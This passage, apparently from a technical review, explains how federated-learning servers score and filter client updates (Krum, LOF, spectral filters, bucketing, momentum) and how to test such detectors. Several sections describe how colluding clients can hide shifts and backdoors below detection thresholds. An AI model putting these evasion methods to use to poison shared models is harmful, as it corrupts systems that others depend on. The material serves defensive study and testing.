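Gradients shrink as a model approaches a good solution, but the noise from sampling training examples usually doesn't shrink as quickly. Suppose n = 50, f = 10, the gradient has length 1 and the noise has length 0.04. Then sin α is about 0.79, and the theorem guarantees, on average, at least 21% of the progress that the true gradient would give. With the same noise, the theorem guarantees nothing once the gradient's length falls below 0.79. Each time the gradient's length halves, clients need four times as many examples to keep meeting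 the condition.

A second theorem by Blanchard and colleagues covers the whole of training. It assumes that the loss is smooth, that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and that the loss curves upwards far from the solution. It concludes that the gradient converges to zero, but it also assumes that the noise condition holds everywhere, including near the solution. They therefore interpret the theorem more cautiously, as showing that training reaches a region where the gradient is no longer than η · √d · σ, and that malicious clients may be able to bias the result within that region.

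For example, a model with one parameter x might have a loss of x²/2, so its gradient is x and the best value of x is zero. If each honest estimate has noise of 0.1 and 10 of the 50 clients are malicious, the theorem guarantees only that training brings x to within about 1.96 of zero. By comparison, the average of 50 honest estimates would have noise of about 0.014.

Both theorems assume equal client data, and neither guarantees that malicious clients will have worse Krum scores than honest ones. Krum could select a malicious update in every round and still be Byzantine resilient, as long as the selected updates reduced the loss on average. A backdoored update can do that, because it can still improve the model on ordinary inputs.

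## What the scores cannot guarantee

Better proofs might tighten the bounds on Krum or LOF. Other limits would remain, because they follow from what the updates themselves can reveal.

### Two rounds that look the same

Suppose that ten clients train a model with one parameter, and the server knows that exactly three are malicious. Seven clients send 0 and three send 5. The three clients at 5 may be colluding attackers, in which case the honest average is 0. They may instead be honest hospitals with rare patients, while three of the clients at 0 are malicious and imitating typical clients. The honest average is then 15/7, or about 2.14.

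The server receives the same ten numbers in both rounds, so any score calculated from them is the same in both. Changing k, the bandwidth or the cut-off does not help tell the rounds apart. A detector that flags the clients at 5 with 90% probability when they are colluders is just as likely to flag them when they are hospitals.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) extends this argument to the whole of training. Let δ be the malicious share of clients, and let ζ² be an upper bound on the mean squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their average. For any training method and any number of rounds, there is a set of clients for which the squared length of the final gradient is at least a constant multiple of δζ².

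The two rounds also show how much error is unavoidable. *Fixing by Mixing* rates a rule by a coefficient κ, where the squared error of the rule's result is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the first round, the honest variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. In the second, returning 0 gives a squared error of 4.59 with an honest variance of 6.12, so κ must be at least 0.75. In general, κ cannot be below f/(n − 2f). With 100 clients, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 malicious clients, 0.33 for 20 and 4.5 for 45.

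A server that doesn't know the number of malicious clients, f, can safely overestimate it. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that a rule with a given κ for f malicious clients keeps that κ when fewer are present. But a server that plans for 20 malicious clients when there are only 10 can't guarantee a κ below 0.33.

The limit on training assumes that honest clients' gradients still differ when the shared model is as good as it can be. A model with enough parameters may fit all their data at once, in which case the honest gradients all shrink to zero and malicious updates become easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the solution if the typical difference between honest gradients stays below a fraction B of the average gradient's length, where B² < 1/(60cδ), c measures the quality of the aggregation rule,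 and δ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. With c = 1 and 10% of clients malicious, B must be below 0.41.

### Information from outside the round

To tell the hospitals from the colluders, the server needs information that the round's updates don't contain.

One source of evidence is trusted data. A test set that included rare patients could show whether the updates at 5 improved predictions for them, but one made up of typical patients could make the hospitals look harmful.

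A second source is each client's history. In *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues forecast clients' models from earlier rounds and treat large forecasting errors as suspicious. They designed this filter to work even when more than half of the clients are malicious. To test its premise, they compared one honest and one malicious client over 50 rounds of training on handwritten digits. The honest client's models were more predictable from one round to the next under all four attacks. The evidence was weakest for an attack that relies on small deviations, but it was still statistically significant (p = 0.00008).

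Two clients are a small sample, and attackers who behave consistently could presumably evade this filter, as they can evade KeTS. The theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues also applies to servers that keep records of every round, so those records help only if attackers behave differently from honest clients over time.

The third source is information about who the clients are, such as a reliable record that the clients at 5 are hospitals with unusual patients. Registration also makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many clients, but it can't rule out that someone has taken over a hospital's computer.

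### A shift hidden by noise

Malicious clients don't need to imitate rare data if honest updates are noisy. Suppose, as before, that each honest update is a common vector g plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters. The noise has a length of about σ√d. A malicious client sends g plus a shift of length a, without any noise. The typical squared distances are

between two honest updates: 2dσ²

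between the malicious update and an honest one: a² + dσ².

The malicious update is therefore no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other, as long as its shift a is at most σ√d. With a million parameters, this allows a shift of up to 1,000σ. If the client left the usual noise in its update, a shift of only 92σ would be noticeable. With an LOF cut-off of 1.5, a lone attacker could shift its noise-free update by about 1,870σ. The attacker would need a good estimate of g, which the usual threat model allows.

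Such a shift does far more damage than noise of the same length. Noise points in a different direction for each client and mostly cancels in the average, but colluding clients can all shift their updates in the same direction. If 10 of 100 clients send the same shift of 1,000σ, the plain average moves by 100σ in that direction. Noise typically moves the average by only about 0.1σ along any one direction.

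*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argues that a proof of convergence is not enough, because distance-based rules leave attackers room that grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. The paper's rule, Bulyan, selects updates by applying Krum repeatedly, then trims extreme values in each coordinate. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f malicious ones, so it tolerates 24 in 100, compared with 48 for Krum. Bulyan limits the change to any single parameter, but small errors can still add up across parameters. For example, an error of 0.1σ in each of a million parameters has a total length of 100σ.

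Statisticians had already met this problem when estimating averages from contaminated data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that outliers in high dimensions can shift the average significantly even when nobody can identify them individually. If a fraction ε of the points is malicious, the coordinate-wise median can have an error of order ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

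*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins by removing any point that is far from too many others, which closely resembles nearest-neighbour detection. The remaining points can still be slightly more than order √d from the true average, so this step only prepares the data for a stronger method.

### Spectral filters

The stronger method looks for a direction in which the updates vary too much. Colluders can each keep a normal distance from honest clients, but to move the average they have to push in a common direction, which increases the variance along it. A spectral filter uses this in four steps:

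1. The server finds the direction along which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, it stops and averages the remaining updates.
3. Otherwise, it measures how far each update lies from the mean along that direction.
4. It removes the most extreme updates, or gives them less weight, and repeats the process.

In the example with 10 colluders, the variance along their common shift is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1,000σ)², or 90,000σ². The honest noise has a total variance of about a million σ², but 100 updates span at most 99 directions, so the noise contributes about 10,000σ² to each. The shift stands out clearly, even though no distance between a colluder and an honest client is unusual.

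These filters are guaranteed to keep the error within a constant times √‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the variance of the honest updates in their most variable direction. The corresponding bound for medians has an extra factor of √d, where d is the dimension. In the experiments reported in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the filter's error stayed nearly constant as the dimension grew, while the errors of earlier methods increased. The theory needed adjustment before these experiments because a direct implementation of an earlier algorithm often removed no outliers.

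The gain is smaller when there are far fewer updates than parameters. In the example, the filter can't distinguish the colluders from noise once their shift falls to about 330σ, because the variance from the shift is then only 10,000σ². The filter therefore reduces the largest hidden shift by a factor of three rather than a thousand. With 1,000 clients and the same malicious share, the limit would be about 105σ. A lone attacker in a round of 100 can still shift its update by the full 1,000σ, but this moves the average by only 10σ.

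The dimension d therefore still has an effect through √‖Σ‖, which the server must estimate from a small number of updates. Diakonikolas and Kane's result for normally distributed data needs on the order of d/ε² samples to reach an error that depends only on ε. For a million parameters and 10% malicious clients, that is about 100 million updates.

Memory is a further obstacle. According to *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), the standard algorithms need memory of order d², where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, a full table of covariances at four bytes per entry takes four terabytes. A server with only 100 updates can avoid this by finding the direction from the 100 × 100 table of their inner products, which takes about as much computation as the table of distances.

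*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a randomised calculation whose running time grows almost in proportion to nd. Its filter was about 15 times faster than an earlier one for 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. It also replaces the fixed variance threshold with a check on whether the variance has stopped changing, so the server doesn't need clean updates to set one. The filter mitigated all ten attacks in the tests and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The theory requires fewer than one malicious client in 12, although the filter still worked in tests with one in five.

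A spectral filter may still remove the hospitals with rare patients, because their shared difference from other clients also creates a direction with high variance.

### Honest clients with different data

A neighbour-based rule can fail when clients hold different data, even if every client is honest. Suppose that 11 clients always send −1 and ten always send 1, so the average is about −0.05. With f = 0, Krum counts 19 neighbours and gives a score of 36 to each client at −1 and 40 to each client at 1. It therefore returns −1 in every round, and the ten clients at 1 never influence the model.

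Karimireddy and colleagues found the same effect with 20 honest clients classifying handwritten digits, where each successive digit was rarer than the last. Krum's accuracy was 98.0% when clients had equal data and 89.9% when they did not, while plain averaging reached 98.8% in both cases. Even 89.9% overstates how well Krum's model worked, because it had learned only the two or three most common digits.

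In the same paper, the researchers tested an attack in which malicious clients copy an honest client so that its data get too much weight. With data that were balanced but differed between clients, and with five of 25 clients malicious, accuracy was 37.3% under Krum and 92.7% under plain averaging. Each copied update is identical to an honest one, so only the repetition could reveal the attackers.

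Their remedy, bucketing, divides the updates at random into groups of s, averages each group and passes the averages to the aggregation rule. This reduces the mean squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s, but it can multiply the malicious share by s. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, groups of two produce 50 averages, of which up to 20 contain a malicious update. Groups of three produce 34 averages, so the 20 malicious updates could contaminate a majority of them.

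The guarantee for Krum with bucketing holds for groups of two only if fewer than one client in eight is malicious. In the experiments, groups of two raised Krum's accuracy under the copying attack from 37.3% to 53.2%, still far below that of plain averaging. Bucketing also makes detection harder, since a high score applies to a group and does not show which client caused it.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, groups updates by distance instead. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including the update itself, and then applies the usual rule. In the earlier round with updates 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and f = 1, each honest update becomes 2 and the malicious one becomes 4. Krum then returns 2, the honest average, whereas without mixing it could return 1.

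In the round with seven clients at 0 and three at 5, mixing leaves the zeros unchanged and turns each 5 into 2.14. Krum still returns 0 and ignores the three clients, whether they are colluders or hospitals. This is consistent with the lower bound on κ, which mixing cannot improve on.

If a rule has a coefficient of κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). This is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant matters in a real round. For κ = 1, the new bound improves on the original coefficient only if fewer than one client in 17 is malicious. Even for a very large κ, the malicious share must be below one in nine.

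The experimental results are much better than this bound suggests. The experiments used 17 clients, four of them malicious, and handwritten digits with very unequal data. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and the trimmed mean discards the extreme values in each coordinate before averaging.

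| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%, so mixing did not remove the damage. The figures also show the best accuracy reached at any point in 800 training steps, and a server without test data could not identify that point. Even so, mixing gave the best worst-case result for every rule. It uses the same table of distances as a nearest-neighbour score, so a server that already has the table can add mixing with little extra computation. The server should calculate its suspicion scores before mixing, because mixing pulls malicious updates towards honest ones.

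To get a stronger guarantee, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) replaces the total variance of the honest gradients with their variance in the most variable direction, as spectral filters do. If honest clients differ equally in 100 independent directions, the total variance is 100 times the variance in any one direction, so the bound on the length of the error could shrink by a factor of ten. If they differ mostly in one direction, as with a single group of unusual hospitals, the bound barely improves.

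### Small shifts over many rounds

A shift that is too small to detect in any one round can still cause a large error when it is repeated over many rounds. Suppose a model has one parameter x and a loss of μx²/2, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. Honest gradients have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 of 100 clients subtract 0.5 from theirs in every round. Each malicious update is well within the normal range, but training settles at x = 0.05/μ instead of zero. The error is 0.05 for μ = 1 and 5 for μ = 0.01.

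Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every method that does not track clients across rounds. Even when clients have equal data, such a method can retain an excess loss of order δσ²/μ, however long it trains. The theorem covers Krum, the medians and any detector that scores each round separately.

The formal conditions are hard to meet, since covering 1,000 rounds requires at least 32 malicious clients. But attacks of this kind also work in practice. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, one such attack significantly reduced accuracy under every robust rule tested.

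The defence is momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients. In each round, the client calculates

new momentum = β · (old momentum) + (1 − β) · (new gradient)

and sends the result in place of the gradient. Independent noise partly cancels over the rounds, but a constant shift does not. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of the noise eventually falls to 23% of its original value, so the shift of 0.5 grows from half a standard deviation to 2.2. With β = 0.99, it grows to about 7, and a score could detect it easily.

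Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, when client data are equal, combining momentum with a suitable robust rule lets the gradient converge to zero despite malicious clients. They recommend centred clipping, which limits how far each client's vector can be from the previous round's result before averaging. In their tests, momentum also generally improved the other rules, including Krum.

The proven error bound for centred clipping has an unoptimised constant of c = 4,000. With 10% of clients malicious, the bound allows an error 20 times the typical distance between honest vectors, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound is. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later presented an attack that gets around centred clipping by exploiting the momentum the server broadcasts.

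Momentum averages away the noise within each client but leaves the differences between clients. A hospital whose patients shift its gradient by 0.5 then stands out as much as an attacker with the same shift. In the bucketing experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough to protect training when client data differed.

Momentum also requires the same clients to take part repeatedly, because a phone that the server samples only once has no running average to send. The set of malicious clients must stay the same too. If an attacker can control a different set in each round, the lower bound applies even to methods with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore suggest registering participants in advance. Gabrielli and colleagues consider a fixed set of attackers unrealistic, since someone could compromise an honest client at any time. Their simulated attacker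 chooses new clients at random in each round.

### Position and behaviour

Even an update very close to the honest average can contain a backdoor, because its distance from other updates doesn't determine what the model will do with an unfamiliar input. Suppose a model adds up three weighted inputs, and the third input is zero in all ordinary data. Adding 5 to the third weight has no effect on ordinary data but raises the output by 5 whenever the third input is 1. Adding 5 to the first weight instead would change almost every prediction, even though the two changes are equally large in Euclidean distance.

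If honest clients never altered the third weight in this small model, checking that weight alone would expose the change. A deep network uses the same parameters to process ordinary inputs and triggers, so there may be no single parameter to check.

Many known attacks can be detected. Lee and colleagues observe that poisoned gradients, including those from backdoor attacks, are often much larger than clean ones, which explains why filters can stop them. But they warn that other attacks might achieve a malicious goal without shifting the average much in any round, and they exclude such attacks from the scope of their defence. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors that exploit unequal data an open problem.

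Comparing the models' outputs only partly solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 probes are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^1888 possible 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images, and a backdoor might not change how a model represents those probes.

Limiting the size of accepted shifts can still make a backdoor harder to plant. The attacker may need more clients or more rounds, and honest training can weaken the hidden behaviour in the meantime. An operator mainly worried about backdoors should also inspect the finished model, since normal scores in every round do not rule one out.

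## Setting the cut-off and testing the detector

A ranking shows which updates are most isolated, but the server still has to decide how many to exclude. In many rounds the right number is zero. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, about one round in three contains no malicious client. With one malicious client among the 100, nine rounds in ten contain none. A cut-off rule therefore has to work both in rounds with malicious clients and in rounds without them.

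### Cut-off rules with and without an attacker

Suppose that in one round, six honest clients score 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1, 1.05 and 1.1, and four malicious clients each score 3. In another round, all ten clients are honest, and two clients have each of the scores 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1. In earlier attack-free rounds, 99% of scores were below 1.2. The table shows what each rule does in the two rounds.

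| Rule | Four malicious clients | No malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude scores above 1.5 | Excludes all four | Excludes no one |
| Exclude the four highest scores | Excludes all four | Excludes four honest clients |
| Exclude scores above the attack-free 99th percentile, 1.2 | Excludes all four | Excludes no one |
| Exclude scores more than 3 standard deviations above the mean | Excludes no one (cut-off 4.90) | Excludes no one (cut-off 1.22) |
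| Exclude scores more than 0.5 standard deviations above the mean | Excludes all four (cut-off 2.32) | Excludes four honest clients (cut-off 1.04) |
| Weight each client by 1/score | Cuts the malicious share of the weight from 40% to 18% | Gives each client between 9% and 11% |

A fixed cut-off works if a given score means the same thing in every round. This is roughly true of LOF, for which Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.5, but not of the k-distance or the Krum score, which shrink as the updates get smaller. If honest k-distances start at 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.5, an attacker has to stay within 2.5 times the honest distance. Once honest distances have fallen to 0.02, the same cut-off allows 25 times the honest distance.

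*Secure-CHG* (2026) calls this kind of problem "late-stage failure" and says it affects Krum and several other defences because shrinking updates make the differences between clients negligible. Shrinking alone can't explain it for Krum or LOF, since Krum's ranking and LOF's scores stay the same when all distances shrink by the same factor. The failure could still occur if attackers shrink their updates too, or if random noise comes to dominate the honest updates.

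Removing a fixed number of clients, as Multi-Krum does, guarantees false alarms when there is no attacker. A server that always drops 20 of 100 updates has a false positive rate of 20% in a clean round. Setting the cut-off at a percentile of the current round's scores has the same effect, because some clients are always in the top 1%.

Setting the cut-off at a percentile of the scores from attack-free rounds avoids this. If the server has N such scores and uses the m-th highest as its cut-off, a new honest score exceeds it with probability m/(N + 1), provided that the old and new scores are interchangeable. With 999 scores, the tenth highest gives a false positive rate of 1%. But 100 rounds with the same ten hospitals provide 1,000 scores from only ten clients, and these are weak evidence of how an eleventh hospital would score. And if attackers supplied more than 1% of the supposedly clean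 scores, the 99th percentile could be one of theirs.

The three-standard-deviation rule fails in small rounds because an extreme score also raises the mean and the standard deviation. Among n scores, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean. For n = 10 the limit is 2.85, so the rule can never exclude anyone. Colluders hide each other even in larger rounds. If f clients share the same high score and all the others share a lower one, the high scores are

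√[(n − f)(n − 1)/(n·f)]

standard deviations above the mean, however extreme they are. With ten colluders among 100 clients, this is 2.98, so the rule misses all of them.

Using medians solves most of this problem. The server takes the median score, finds the median distance of the scores from it, and multiplies that distance by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A cut-off three of these units above the median is 1.74 in the round with four malicious clients and 1.22 in the clean round, and it makes no errors in either.

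Down-weighting never fully excludes any client, honest or malicious. Its effect on honest clients in a clean round depends on how steeply the weight falls as the score rises. Weighting by 1/score barely affects the honest clients above, while FLARE's exponential weights can leave some honest clients with almost no influence.

### How many flagged clients are malicious

With unequal client data, Zhang and colleagues' LOF detector caught 99.4% of malicious clients and flagged 1.6% of honest ones. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 updates were malicious, it would flag about 99 of them and 158 of the 9,900 honest updates, so only about 39% of the flagged updates would be malicious.

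| Malicious share of updates | Malicious share of flagged updates |
|---|---|
| 20% | 94% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

Excluding 158 honest updates in 10,000 may hardly affect the average, so the detector can still be worth using. It would be much harder to justify banning clients or accusing their owners on this evidence. If 1% of updates are malicious, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.11% for 90% of flags to be correct.

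Showing that a detector meets this standard takes a lot of data. Even with no false alarms, the server would need about 2,700 independent honest updates to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.11%. One false alarm among 300 clients, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack-free runs, is consistent with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

Repeated flags are weaker evidence of malice when false alarms are not independent, and an honest client with unusual data can be flagged in every round. With independent false alarms, 97.5% of the clients flagged twice in a row would be malicious. Suppose instead that the server always flags 1% of honest clients because of their data and flags the others 0.6% of the time, so the overall false positive rate is still 1.6%. Of 10,000 clients, 100 are malicious and 99 are honest clients that it always flags. After three rounds, these two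 groups account for almost everyone flagged every time, so only about half of the clients flagged every time are malicious, and further rounds don't improve that figure.

The server can check whether false alarms are independent between rounds by counting how many clients it flags in both of two attack-free rounds. If they were independent, it would flag about three of the 9,900 honest clients twice, but in this example it would flag about 99 twice.

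### Checking for an attack before filtering

A server can also avoid false alarms by filtering only when something suggests an attack. Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, proposed the following method:

1. The server compares each client's model with the previous shared model and with the model the same client sent in the previous round, using cosine similarity.
2. If every similarity is at least γ, it averages all the models.
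3. Otherwise, it measures each model's Euclidean distance from the previous shared model and excludes those more than λ standard deviations above the mean distance.

To save computation, the server uses only the models' second-to-last layer in these comparisons. Step 3 doesn't use nearest neighbours, but the k-distance or LOF could replace the distance it uses.

Han, Wu and colleagues published a version called CustodianFL under the same title in 2026. They describe step 3 as a three-sigma rule, but their default for λ is 0.5. In tests with 40% of clients malicious, they tried values from 0.5 to 3, and 0.5 worked best. The limit above helps explain this result, because when four of ten clients have the same extreme score, that score is at most 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

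In a clean round, the same setting would flag about 31% of honest updates if their scores follow a normal distribution, since that share lies more than 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. The paper's theorem bounds the false positive rate at 0.15% for λ = 3 and at 70% for λ = 0.5. The method's performance without an attacker therefore depends almost entirely on step 2.

Han and colleagues tested that step with ten clients, four of them malicious. With γ = 0.5, it was correct at least 93% of the time in every setting. However, a single client can trigger the filter. If each honest client has a 1% chance of falling below γ, the filter runs in about 10% of clean rounds with ten clients and about 63% with 100 clients.

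Step 2 can also miss subtle attacks, because it compares models rather than updates and uses only one layer. If that layer's weight vector has length 100 in the shared model, a change at right angles to it needs a length of 173 to lower the cosine similarity to 0.5. A backdoor that changes the layer only slightly, or not at all, would not trigger the filter, and the server would then average in every malicious update. The main tests used cruder attacks, such as random or all-zero weights, along with flipped labels and an attempt to replace the whole model.

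The 2023 version assumes that attackers do not adapt to the defence. CustodianFL adds a variant for attackers who do. In this variant, the server compares all the layers, clips the models to a randomly chosen length and uses Multi-Krum to build a new reference from the current round. With 40% of clients malicious, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack for both 10 and 30 clients.

One of the paper's measures is unsuitable for judging false alarms. It divides the number of correct flags by the number of all flags plus all malicious submissions, so a perfect detector scores 0.5. If no submissions are malicious, the score is zero for any number of false alarms.

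### LOF beside other outlier detectors

Mapakshi and colleagues compared LOF with three general-purpose outlier detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around normal points. Robust covariance fits an ellipse to most of the data and flags points outside it.

The researchers trained several kinds of model on handwritten digits for ten rounds, using 50 or 100 clients, 25% of them malicious. The malicious clients attacked in every round, in the middle 30% of rounds or in the last 30%. The detectors used each client's loss and its precision, recall and F1 score for each digit, rather than comparing updates. The researchers built and tuned the detectors using labels that identified the malicious clients.

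| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 97.0% |
| Isolation forest | 88.8% |
| LOF | 87.8% |
| Robust covariance | 81.9% |

These accuracies are hard to interpret without separate figures for misses and false alarms. If 25% of the test cases were malicious, a detector that flagged no one would be 75% accurate. At that share, LOF's 87.8% could mean that it caught about half of the malicious clients and flagged no honest ones, or that it caught all the malicious clients and flagged 16% of the honest ones.

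The researchers then used the one-class SVM to filter clients during training. When attackers manipulated their models in every round, filtering raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 9.8% to 81.3%. But it made some results worse, lowering another network's accuracy from 91.6% to 86.1% when attackers mislabelled data in the last rounds. The attack-free results, including the losses, are identical in the tables with and without detection. This suggests that the researchers did not rerun the attack-free case with the detector, and so did not measure how much false alarms harm training when no one attacks.

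The comparison is a poor guide to choosing a score for model updates. LOF might rank differently if it were computed on distances between updates, and a server rarely has labelled attackers to tune on. If the clients report their own performance figures, malicious clients can also falsify them.

### Why published tests can mislead

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. The review extended a 2023 study by four of the same five researchers, which used one defence as its case study. About 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. About half used equally distributed data, about 40% used simple attacks such as flipped labels or random noise, and only 4% reported results for individual clients.

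These choices can change the conclusion. The researchers tested the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. Under standard federated averaging, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by about 50 points on CIFAR-10, the largest drop among the other datasets. They also tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's update from past rounds and flags clients with large prediction errors. With slightly noisy features or labels, FLDetector made no errors on images of digits or clothing. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client has one person's writing, it missed every malicious client.

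Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that kept malicious updates close to FLDetector's predictions. With standard federated averaging and 20% of clients malicious, the detector missed every malicious client on digit and clothing images. On CIFAR-10, it missed 67% of the malicious clients and flagged 17% of the honest ones.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that tests often make attackers too strong. Many studies put a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, although real servers sample clients at random. About 70 of 100 clients would have to be malicious for a random sample of ten to contain at least four attackers 99% of the time. The researchers recommend random sampling with 1 to 10% of clients malicious, and with clients that differ in data, computing power and connections. In their tests under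 such conditions, several backdoors became unreliable or visibly damaged the model's normal accuracy, though some still worked well on images and text.

The two criticisms are compatible, and a server's detector needs both kinds of test. Khan and colleagues' attacks show how a detector can fail, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues' conditions give a better idea of how often an attacker would have the opportunity to use them.

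### A test plan

1. Train without attackers, once with the detector off and once with it on. Compare the accuracy, record how often each client is flagged, and set the cut-off from these runs.
2. Repeat this with equal data, with Dirichlet parameters such as 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and with clients in a few distinct groups. Vary the amount of local training as well, because it changes the length of honest updates.
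3. Run each attack against plain averaging. If the attack fails there, it can't show whether the detector helps.
4. Vary the malicious share from zero to the largest that the server should tolerate. Use random sampling, and also rounds that contain the maximum number of attackers.
5. Let the attackers collude and give them the scoring rule, k, the bandwidth and the cut-off.
6. Try a range of values for k, the bandwidth and the cut-off. Choose the settings on some runs and report results on others.
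7. Report misses and false alarms separately, and report accuracy for each class and each group of clients as well as the average.

How the data is divided in step 2 matters especially for neighbour scores. One common method assigns clients to as many groups as there are classes and gives the clients in each group nearly the same mix of data. With 100 clients and ten classes, each client has about nine close neighbours, so the results may change abruptly once k exceeds nine. Khan and colleagues found that Dirichlet splits look more like real federated data. On the most uneven data they tested, the same attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy on clothing images to 75% with the grouped split and 59% with a Dirichlet split.

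Step 3 avoids crediting the detector with stopping an attack that would have done no harm anyway. When Khan and colleagues trained a language model with Stack Overflow users as clients, one strong attack had no effect on plain averaging if fewer than 5% of clients were malicious.

For step 5, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, provide a benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. Three of the attacks are especially relevant to neighbour scores:

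- Min-Max shifts an update as far as possible without making it farther from any honest update than two honest updates are from each other. If honest updates differ by independent noise, this allows a shift of about σ√d, the hidden shift calculated earlier.
- Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances to the honest updates, which closely resembles the Krum score.
- Mimic copies an honest client's update.

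The tester can attack a different score by starting from the honest average, choosing a harmful direction and finding the largest shift in that direction that stays below the server's actual cut-off. The tester should repeat the search with different numbers of colluders and different amounts of noise between their updates, since sending identical updates is not always the best strategy. *BackFed* (2025) provides a separate benchmark for backdoors.

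The server can save the table of distances from each round and recalculate the scores for every setting in step 6 without retraining the model. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, the tables take up about 20 megabytes. But excluding clients changes the shared model and therefore all later updates, so the chosen settings still need a full training run.

The average in step 7 can hide serious losses. Khan and colleagues trained a model on images in which one class had ten times as many examples as each of the others. Its overall accuracy was 68%, but its accuracy averaged over the classes was 52%. Results from the final round alone can also be misleading, because accuracy and attack success fluctuate between rounds. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest reporting the mean and the variation over the last 10% of rounds.

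### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every score is near 1 | Nearly equal distances, k close to n, or too wide a bandwidth | The spread of the distances, then a smaller k or bandwidth |
| The server always excludes the same clients | Unusual data, little data, a processing fault or a persistent attacker | Dataset sizes, client records and the client's software |
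| The server excludes the same number every round | A quota, or a percentile taken within the round | The rule's behaviour in clean rounds |
| The server never excludes anyone from a small round | A three-standard-deviation rule with ten or fewer clients | A cut-off based on medians or clean rounds |
| Flags disappear late in training | A fixed cut-off on distances that shrink | Honest distances over time |
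| Scores are infinite or undefined | Identical updates, or a bandwidth so small that densities round to zero | Duplicates, then a calculation with logarithms |
| The server keeps outliers and excludes typical clients | An inverted ratio or comparison, as in LoMar's printed rule | A small example worked by hand |
| A small change in k replaces most of the flagged clients | Chance differences in distance, or hubs | Neighbour counts and repeated clean runs |
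| A backdoor works although all scores are normal | A representation that omits the change, or an attacker who imitates honest updates | Other layers, model outputs and the finished model |

When the detector repeatedly flags the same clients, the cause may be easy to fix, such as a bug in a client's data processing. Correcting the bug lets the client contribute useful updates again, whereas excluding the client leaves the bug in place.

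Planting an artificial outlier helps distinguish programming errors from difficult data. The tester can take one honest update from a clean round and add a random vector long enough to double its distance from the others. If honest updates are all about equally far apart, the altered update's LOF should be about 2. If the score stays near 1, the fault is probably in the code or the settings. If the detector scores the planted update correctly but misses real attacks, it is working as designed, and catching those attacks requires a different representation of the updates or information from outside the round.
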